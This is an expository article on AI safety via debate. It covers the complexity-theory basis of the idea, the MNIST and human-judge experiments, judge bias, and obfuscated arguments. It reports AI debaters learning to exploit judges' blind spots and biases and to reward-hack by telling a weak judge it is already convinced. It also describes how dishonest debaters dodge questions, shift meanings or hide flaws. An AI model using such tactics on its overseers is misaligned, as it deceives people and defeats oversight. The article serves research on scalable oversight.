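# AI safety via debate: the analogy with interactive proofs and the objection from biased human judges

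## The 2018 debate proposal and its theorem

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, the judge names a winner, and training pushes each system to win. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed it in 2018. They also presented a theorem from computational complexity theory, the field that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The theorem states that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can reach the right answer to a very wide range of questions that the judge could never work through alone.

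The proposal responds to a weakness in the usual way of teaching an AI system what people want. Human raters pick the outputs they prefer, and training shifts the system towards those. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Given a proof thousands of pages long, or a plan whose consequences nobody can foresee, they can only reward what looks good to them. *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of talk slides (Irving, 2019), illustrates this worry with two curves, the reward a person would predict and the actual reward, which diverge once the system passes human level. The hope behind debate is that a person who could never have found a flaw may still recognise it when an opponent points it out.

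### The rules of the game

A debate starts with a question, which both debaters see. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one, so the rules don't force either to lie. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit; Irving's slides suggest 20 to 100 in total. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Because human time is expensive, the plan was to train another model to predict human verdicts and let it judge many of the training debates.

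The 2018 paper's running example is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the debate stopped there, the judge would have only a first impression of the two places. Alice adds that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has a much smaller question to settle, whether a passport can arrive that quickly, and could answer it with a phone call.

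The judge never hears the countless other things Alice might have said about Bali, but this need not matter, because Alice wants to win. If she had a better objection than the passport, she would have used it, so a judge who sees Bob deal with her best objection can ignore the rest. A single line of argument stands in for the whole tree of possible arguments, much as an amateur can see who won a finished game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. For the same reason, a debater has to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas in competitive debating between people a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered.

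The proposal depends on the claim that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy and training should find it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei offered the claim as a hypothesis to test on real judges, and they named belief bias (people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion) among the ways it could fail. The theorem concerns an idealised version of the game in which the claim is true.

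### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists mainly distinguish between running times that grow polynomially with the length of the question, such as its square or cube, and those that grow exponentially, doubling with every added symbol or so. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is testing whether a number is prime.

NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, but checking whether a given assignment works is quick.

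PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Because a machine can reuse its memory, it can run for exponentially many steps within that limit. A typical PSPACE problem is deciding which player can force a win in a board game that ends within polynomially many moves. NP contains P, and PSPACE contains both. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

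### The theorem, one debater at a time

Irving, Christiano and Amodei modelled the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time and returns yes or no. Without debaters, the judge answers a question q by computing H(q) and can solve only problems in P.

The next case adds one debater, who may show the judge a statement x. The debater can succeed exactly when some x makes H(q, x) output yes. This is the definition of NP, with x as the certificate. Direct human feedback on an AI system's answers corresponds to NP because the system gives an answer and a person checks it.

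With an opponent added, Alice shows x, Bob responds with y, and the judge rules. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) is yes. For example, the question might be whether a given electronic circuit can be replaced by a smaller one that does the same job with at most 50 gates. Alice's x is the smaller circuit. The judge can't test it on every input, since a circuit with 100 input wires has 2^100 possible inputs. But if Alice's circuit is wrong, Bob can name an input on which the two circuits disagree, and the judge only has to run each circuit once on that input.

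Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula and moves the judge up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the requirement that, on every input, the honest side must be able to force the correct verdict against any strategy of the other side.

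Counting primes shows how a long debate gets its power. Suppose Alice says there are 12 primes from 1 to 32, when there are 11. The rules require her to split her count between the two halves of the range. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice splits her count for that half, and they repeat this on ever smaller ranges.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
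| 1–32 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 1–16, 6 in 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 17–24, 3 in 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 25–28, 2 in 29–32 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 25–26, 1 in 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 0 | 27 is prime, 28 is not |

Bob points at 27. The judge notices that 27 is 3 times 9, and Alice loses. Her numbers have to add up at every stage, so a false total always leaves a false count in at least one half, and Bob can keep choosing a false half until a single number is left. If she had told the truth, every count would have been right and Bob would have had no error to find. The judge does only a few additions and tests one number for primality. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and playing the same game over that count takes about 40 halvings, with the judge still testing one number.

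The general proof can work the same way, with a computation in place of the range. A computation that uses s bits of memory may run for something like 2^s steps, but a snapshot of its memory at any moment is only about s bits long. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and writes down the snapshot at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice supplies the midpoint of that half, and after about s rounds they are down to two snapshots one step apart. The judge checks whether the second follows from the first. Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins by exploring the tree of possible debates branch by branch, storing only the current branch.

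The judge needs to read only part of the transcript. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that a judge can settle any question that debate can efficiently decide while reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Alice writes out the judge's own computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge looks up that step. For a computation with a million elementary logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

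### Why this is not IP = PSPACE

Accounts of debate often connect the theorem with the more famous IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. Both theorems characterize the class PSPACE, but they describe different games and have different proofs.

IP stands for interactive proof. It involves one untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier who runs in polynomial time and tosses coins that the prover can't see. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) uses a definition in which an honest prover must convince the verifier of a true statement with probability above 2/3, and no prover may get a false statement accepted with probability above 1/3.

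In one example of an interactive proof, a prover claims that two networks of n points differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks really differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same network under different labels, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right n times in a row is one in 2^n.

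Shamir's proof uses algebra to get from examples like this to all of PSPACE. It turns a logical formula into a polynomial, which the verifier evaluates at random points of a finite field (a finite system of numbers with its own addition and multiplication). Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the verifier almost always catches a lie about the polynomial.

The debate theorem rests on a result from 1981 and uses no coin flips or polynomials. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied an imaginary computer that branches as it runs. At some steps it accepts if *at least one* branch leads to acceptance, and at others only if *all* of them do. They proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory, and they pointed to winning strategies in two-person games as a natural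 application. If Alice chooses the branch at the "at least one" steps and Bob chooses at the "all" steps, the machine becomes a debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) credits the 1981 paper with introducing the question "with different terminology".

Both routes end at PSPACE, but the distinction between them matters when the judge is a person. Nobody has the source code of human judgement, so we can only ask a person questions and get answers. Complexity theorists usually model this with an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. *Affine Relativization* explains that a theorem "relativizes" if it stays true when every computer in it gains access to an arbitrary oracle. The debate theorem relativizes, but IP = PSPACE does not.

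Chang and colleagues proved the negative half in a strong form by showing that, for almost every randomly chosen oracle, interactive proofs with a single prover can't decide every problem in PSPACE. The problem they used is close to prime counting. The oracle assigns yes or no to each string of n bits, and the question is whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing the oracle's answer on any one string changes the correct answer to the question. The verifier has time to query only polynomially many of the 2^n strings, so for most oracles there is some string it will probably never query. Even with a prover's help, it can't tell the original oracle from one altered at that string.

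Two debaters can settle how many n-bit strings an oracle accepts. Alice states the total and a count for each half of the strings. Bob picks the half where her count is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After n halvings, one string is left, and the judge asks the oracle about it.

In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), Fortnow traced the failure of IP = PSPACE for some oracles to the algebra in its proof. The theorem holds for oracles with an algebraic extension, meaning that they also give answers when the inputs are numbers other than 0 and 1. Human judgement has no such extension. A person can say whether a paragraph is misleading, but can't judge a paragraph whose third bit is 17, because no such paragraph exists. Games with alternating moves don't need an algebraic extension. Fortnow notes that formulas with alternating "there is" and "for all" still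 capture PSPACE when an oracle appears inside them, provided the questions put to the oracle stay polynomially long. This condition seems harmless here, since a human judge couldn't read an exponentially long question.

IP = PSPACE therefore gives no guarantee in this setting, though a single prover could still be useful with human judges. Human judgement is nothing like a random oracle, and Fortnow warned against reading much into results about random oracles. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives this lack of a guarantee as its reason for making provers compete, and treats human judgement as an oracle throughout. *How to Avoid Debate*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, instead develops single-prover methods, arguing that it may be unrealistic to expect two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Like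 the 2023 paper, it accepts that the earlier single-prover results don't carry over immediately.

In his slides, Irving states the point as a rule of thumb, "complexity analogies should relativize", and adds a practical reason for it. The proof for debate is direct ("Just play the game"), whereas the proof of IP = PSPACE first converts the problem into finite-field arithmetic. Irving expects a learned system that plays well on reasonable Go boards to play badly on the converted problem. This argument rests on intuition about machine learning, but it is sensible, because training can only reach strategies that learned systems are able to play.

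### What the theorem assumes

Irving, Christiano and Amodei call their complexity arguments "analogies only", and the idealised assumptions behind those arguments support that description. The debaters have unlimited computation. In the halving proof, Alice must know the state of a machine after an exponential number of steps, and Bob must know it too to catch her in a lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls this assumption too strong, and later protocols drop it, since a lie may survive between limited debaters because nobody can find it. In an example from Irving's slides, Alice argues that there are no black swans because Bob would have found one. The strength of that evidence depends on how good Bob is at finding swans.

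The computation also has to be deterministic. If each step were partly random, a dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes so that each step looked plausible but together they led to a result that would almost never happen. The 2018 paper left this problem open.

Applying the theorem to trained debaters assumes that training produces optimal play. The theorem guarantees that the honest side has a winning strategy, but Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that it doesn't guarantee that the debater will find it. They also doubt that PSPACE is the right measure of what debate can achieve. In their view, even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of such problems, and its advantage over people will more likely come from having learned facts that people haven't. They model debate as a learning problem in which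 the debaters must discover the judge's standards from verdicts alone, and find cases where opposed debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating ones do so after a constant number of mistakes. This is awkward for a method whose appeal is competition, though they constructed the cases for this purpose, and it is unknown how often similar ones would arise in training.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) raises the concern that both agents might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, because there were none to expose. One of them could then start lying again.

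Under the theorem, each problem in PSPACE has *some* suitable judge H, which changes with the problem. The prime game needs a judge who adds correctly and can test a number for primality, while the circuit game needs one who can run circuits. A designer may pick whichever H makes the proof work, but can't pick human judgement in that way, although instructions and training can change it somewhat. H also never makes a mistake. Lechner and colleagues studied learning when the judge occasionally does. They constructed problems where a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes before learning the right answers, but where k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels apart from the corrupted ones, the error rate eventually settles near the rate of corruption, but in their debate setting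 it may never do so.

### The MNIST experiment

The only experiment with measured results in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network, not a person. It was trained beforehand to recognise a digit from six of its inked pixels, then kept fixed. When those pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time.

In the debate version, two players saw the whole image. One committed to the correct digit and the other to a wrong one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. The player whose digit the judge scored higher won. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. With four pixels in total, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. When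 the liar did not have to commit in advance, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

The result is of historical interest, but the setting favored debate. The players were a search algorithm with full access to the judge, which made near-optimal play easy to get. The hard questions about human judges were left to later tests with people, which have continued up to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but under debate they clustered on 8 and 9, because the liar could easily get this judge to classify a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

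## The objection that human judges are biased, and the tests with people

The liar in the MNIST game won mostly by steering the judge towards digits that the judge tended to confuse. The main objection to debate is that trained debaters will exploit human biases in the same way. An optimal debater uses whatever wins with the actual judge. If that judge is biased, the game reliably shows only who can win that judge's vote.

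### How one wrong verdict can decide a debate

Suppose Alice is right about some question and a debate on it has two moves. She opens with x1 or x2, and Bob replies with y1 or y2, so there are four possible debates. A good judge sides with Alice in three of them.

| Opening and reply | Good judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| x1, y1 | Alice | Alice |
| x1, y2 | Alice | Bob |
| x2, y1 | Bob | Bob |
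| x2, y2 | Alice | Alice |

Alice can win before the good judge by opening with x1, whatever Bob replies. The biased judge differs only in ruling for Bob when he answers x1 with y2, perhaps because y2 appeals to something that people already believe. Bob could already win by answering x2 with y1, so Alice now loses whatever she does. The bias cuts her chance of winning from 100% to zero under optimal play, though it would cut it only from 75% to 50% if both players chose their moves at random.

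The 2018 theorem still holds for the biased judge. It guarantees that debate will determine whether Alice has an opening that beats every reply under this judge's verdicts, and in this case she has none.

Where a judge errs matters more than how often. If the judge had wrongly given the debate x2, y2 to Bob, the outcome would not have changed, because Alice didn't need x2. In a game with 1,000 openings and 1,000 replies to each, where Alice deserves to win all million possible debates, a judge who errs on just one reply to each opening is right in 99.9% of debates, yet Bob can win every time by choosing that reply. If the judge instead errs everywhere except after one particular opening, only 0.1% of the judgments are right, but Alice can always win by choosing that opening.

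*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that do safety research. It argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Random and systematic error

Adding more judges helps against random errors but not against a shared misconception. If 101 people judge a debate independently and each is right with probability 60%, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each judge's probability of being right to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

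Average accuracy can hide a mix of questions that most people judge correctly and questions that most people get wrong. Suppose that 70% of people judge correctly on four questions out of five, but only 20% do on the fifth. The average judge is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of 101 people gets nearly all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy stays at about 80% even if more people join. If debaters can influence which questions reach the panel, they can lower its accuracy further.

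The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the bias of human judges as a central weakness of debate. Its 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that repeating a question enough times can deal with random error, but that systematic error requires asking a different question. ("Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check.) The post also distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters would ask them. A low error rate on ordinary questions offers little reassurance if debaters end up asking strange ones.

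### Belief bias and the threshold claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) itself raised the worry that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. The judge's belief bias would then determine the outcome.

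They listed several remedies, including a majority vote among randomly chosen judges. Another was to give more weight to people who judge well, since psychologists had partly predicted belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Instructions might also help, because people score higher on some science tests when the wording directs them to what is known rather than what they believe. Judges might also improve with training or practice. If people judge only some kinds of question reliably, it may be enough to know which kinds.

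Voting among judges removes only random error. Giving good judges more weight can do more, but how much depends on how one identifies them. Irving and colleagues suggested comparing individuals with the majority, which would give more weight to people who share the majority's bias. They also expected good debaters to try to change the judge's belief bias directly, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

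*AI safety via debate* makes the more ambitious claim that the PSPACE argument suggests a threshold of judge performance above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. It leaves open whether people perform above that threshold.

There is no useful threshold of this kind if performance means the share of possible debates that someone judges correctly. In the million-debate game, a judge who is right on 99.9% of them could fail, and one who is right on 0.1% could succeed. The theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, so it doesn't show how many a real judge can make before the method fails. The claim is more plausible if performance means a particular skill. In the halving proof, the judge only has to follow the rules and check one step of a computation, and a person who always did that correctly could judge a debate on any problem in PSPACE. People may be able to do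 this for mathematics or code, but a debate about whether a plan is wise ends in a judgement that no rule settles. The theorem doesn't identify a threshold for that kind of judgement or show that people reach one.

Experiments with AI judges have found a more modest threshold. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat advice from a single model only when the judge was capable enough. Their paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), limits the test to domains with verifiable answers. Judges above this threshold gain something from debate, but it doesn't follow that only the debaters' abilities matter.

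By July 2022, when he was at DeepMind, Irving had changed his mind about the judge's role. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that "the human needs to talk" during the debate, and that judges should be able to ask questions and say what they currently think so that a debater can spot a misunderstanding before the verdict. Filan worried that this would also show a dishonest debater how to manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he wouldn't feel safe if his safety depended on a malicious debater having a poor model of him. He wanted the rules of the game to make honesty win, even against debaters who know the judge well. That standard seems right, but it requires the judge's biases to be harmless even when both debaters know exactly what they are.

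### Early tests with people

The 2018 proposal came with a website where people could play the two debaters and the judge. The debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge could not see, and each debater could reveal one pixel. Irving and colleagues played it informally and found it very hard to lie successfully once the players knew the game. They added that someone could accept this result for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. To test bias better, they suggested choosing a subject on which people tend to give biased answers without help, and seeing whether longer debates reduce the bias.

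*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes work at OpenAI in 2019 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, who looked for ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts. Later studies mostly used reading comprehension. In the design described in Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, two debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read, and they may show the judge verified quotations. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

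Debates of one or two turns did not help judges in such tests, but longer exchanges did better than consultancy. The most encouraging results came from Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, who found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, with human judges reaching up to 88% accuracy. However, the judges were at a disadvantage because they hadn't read the story being debated, and people rarely have strong prior beliefs about the plot of a story they haven't read.

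### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a test close to the one proposed in 2018. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones, and asked them whether specific claims about the disease were true. The participants answered once alone, then again after three rounds with either two opposing AI debaters or one AI consultant. They could question the AI systems, much as Irving had recommended.

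In 448 debate sessions, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In the same number of consultancy sessions, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final gap of 10 points was statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger in the mainstream group (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, not significant) because consultancy misled the mainstream group.

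The results by confidence bear more directly on belief bias. Debate corrected 61.5% of answers when people started out wrong and unsure, but only a third when they started out wrong and highly confident. Consultancy corrected 41.9% in the highly confident group, though the difference from debate may be due to chance. Among highly confident people who started out right, fewer abandoned the right answer after a debate (13.1%) than after consultancy (26.7%).

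Rahman and colleagues used only AI judges to test claims about climate. In a COVID-19 experiment with AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds, accuracy after debate was 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they didn't. Knowing the profile didn't visibly reduce accuracy in that experiment, but nobody had trained the debaters to exploit the profile.

### Trusting the machine

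When a consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always defers to it scores only 50%, which is easy to beat. Real AI systems are right more often than that, and people know it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this harder case. It gave 106 participants 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of the participants also received research guidance written by the same model.

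The guidance did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it.

In a preliminary experiment with 192 other people and an older model, participants who chatted with the model scored 69%, and those who also read one short argument for each side scored 73%. The model alone scored 75%. This was the closest Recchia and colleagues came to testing debate, and they warn that their results are weak evidence about stronger methods, such as debates with several turns. Their objection to the usual baseline still applies. People who judge more accurately with a debate than with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time might still do no better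 than if they simply trusted the model.

### Two experiments from October 2026

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects on which people's beliefs are weaker, such as supersonic aircraft and the imaging of black holes. They recruited 507 participants across five conditions. About half of those in each condition held a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two specific claims before and after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short statements.

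Accuracy on the debated question rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 3% of the time). Accuracy did not improve with a single adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Some participants answered a question on a related subtopic after the debate, and their accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefit extends to related subtopics, but the result was not statistically significant and is compatible with no benefit.

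The main gain also calls for caution, because the group that showed it began well below the roughly 50% of the other groups. That low start may have been chance, in which case the group would probably have improved somewhat even without the debate. Two other groups read debates before discussing them with others. After reading, one rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was significant. All three groups improved, so debate probably did help, though perhaps by less than 16 points.

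The study also tested some of the 2018 remedies. Weighting votes by the judges' confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgements, but only about a quarter reached that level of confidence. UK AISI lists weighting by confidence as an open question for alignment research, and these results modestly support it. When most members of a panel of identical AI judges shared a false belief, expanding the panel from three to seven did not help.

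In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can change verdicts when the evidence stays the same. They preregistered the experiment, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance. 400 people each judged an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story, and 369 remained after checks on attention and reading speed. In most debates, one side argued in a way meant to exploit a known bias: anchoring on early information, deference to jargon, failure to notice fallacies, or a preference for longer arguments. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

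Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the rhetoric (p = .002, 95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone, so we can't tell from this study which of them matter. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the biased side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

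Speaking order may have mattered more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about six times in ten whether it was right or wrong. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories themselves may explain some of this difference. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points is probably an overestimate for ordinary rhetoric. However, a debater trained to win would also favor rhetoric that sways judges.

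These findings don't conflict with those of Carro and colleagues, who compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without manipulation, and had no group that judged the case without a debate. A person can learn from a debate and still be swayed by how one side talks. It's unclear how much the shift would hurt the truthful side. If both debaters used the same tricks, the effects might cancel out. The problem is worse if some tricks help liars more than honest debaters, but we can't tell whether they do from the 8.6-point average over both cases.

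### What training might add

In the 2025 and 2026 experiments with people, nobody trained the debaters to win over human judges. The objection is about what debaters would learn from such training, and so far the evidence on that comes from AI judges. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* points out that training normally updates the debaters while the judge stays fixed, so a strong debater has time to find a weak judge's blind spots. In that project, the debaters' answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

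*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports similarly mixed results in mathematics. With a deliberately weakened judge and no opponent, Alice learned tricks such as announcing that the judge was already convinced. When Bob could reply and Alice could answer him, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as a stronger judge was when Bob replied and Alice could not answer. This suggests that an extra turn can make up for some weakness in the judge. But the weakened judge's verdicts still became less reliable during training, at about the same rate as the stronger judge's.

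## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes, if an argument has a flaw that neither debater can find. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this problem at OpenAI while testing debate with people. They had already fixed several other problems with the rules, but found no fix for this one.

### Debating physics

In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues had people who understood physics debate in front of judges who didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.)

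The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, a much stricter standard than beating a single adviser. Free-form debates didn't reliably work, even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the debate away from the weak part of the argument.

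The team changed the rules each time it found a way to cheat, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) lists the main changes. To stop evasion, the team made debaters break their arguments into explicit claims, and each round focused on one disputed claim. To stop a dishonest debater from steering the debate into irrelevant branches, whoever chose the next claim lost a small part of their score.

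Another change dealt with overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever's forecast looks more accurate afterwards, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored forecasts with a rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily, so that the honest forecast does better on average.

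### Cross-examination

Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. In a debate about a melting iceberg, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does displace more water, but this doesn't imply that any spills. The debater could switch meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

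Cross-examination removes this freedom. The rules save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If its answers are consistent, the opponent attacks whichever step that meaning makes false, and if they vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The experiments used human debaters, who can't be copied, so they replayed the debate when an answer came as a surprise. The researchers also proposed having a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer instead.

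In theory, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" answer has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. In the halving proof of the 2018 theorem, Alice must write out snapshots of a computer's memory, so they must be short enough for the judge to read. With cross-examination, she can commit to a snapshot that is far too long to write out. Bob asks copies of her about single bits of it, and the judge reads only the few bits that matter.

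This result still requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also worried that cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of itself. They suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium for training to converge to.

### A flaw that is there but can't be found

An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere, though neither can find the flawed step. So few steps are flawed that checking at random is unlikely to find one. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and checking 500 has a 50% chance.

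For example, a computer can quickly establish that a large number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. If an odd number p is prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. Practical tests refine this idea. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of the product of two large primes, and RSA encryption relies on this.

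Suppose Alice claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. She splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one of her two claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor lies. He guesses a range, Alice splits it in two, and he has to guess again. After ten rounds, the chance that he is still following the false claim is 1 in 1,024. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, it takes about 1,000 rounds to narrow the range to a single candidate. Bob never had to guess in the prime-counting game, but only because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power.

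Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a debate. Bob could explain to the judge that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof behind a primality test, so his failure to find the factor means little. They worried more about their physics arguments, because those looked like honest arguments. In one case, Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident the distances were equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther, and she couldn't find the flaw in that argument.

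Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, however, Barnes said that they had written such arguments and looked them over, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works or systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

### Why a better judge doesn't help

The judge in such a debate sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step anyone checks is correct. Bob says it contains a mistake he can't locate. Alice replies that he would have found a mistake if there were one.

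The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob, because if Alice's long argument were sound, a dishonest Bob could still claim that it had a flaw he couldn't find. A rule that favoured him would let him defeat any long argument, while a rule that favoured Alice would let obfuscated arguments win. A careful, unbiased judge faces the same choice, and adding more judges or picking better ones doesn't help, because even the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. Judge bias is a different failure, in which the honest debater may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to convince people.

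The problem matters most where an expert knows something for reasons that are hard to spell out. A physicist may see at once that an approach is wrong because similar ones have failed before. An AI system may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Barnes considered how the system could defend such a rule in a debate. It could state how well the rule worked on each half of its training data and invite its opponent to dispute one of the figures. But neither debater will remember its training data in that detail, so the opponent can't tell which figure is false.

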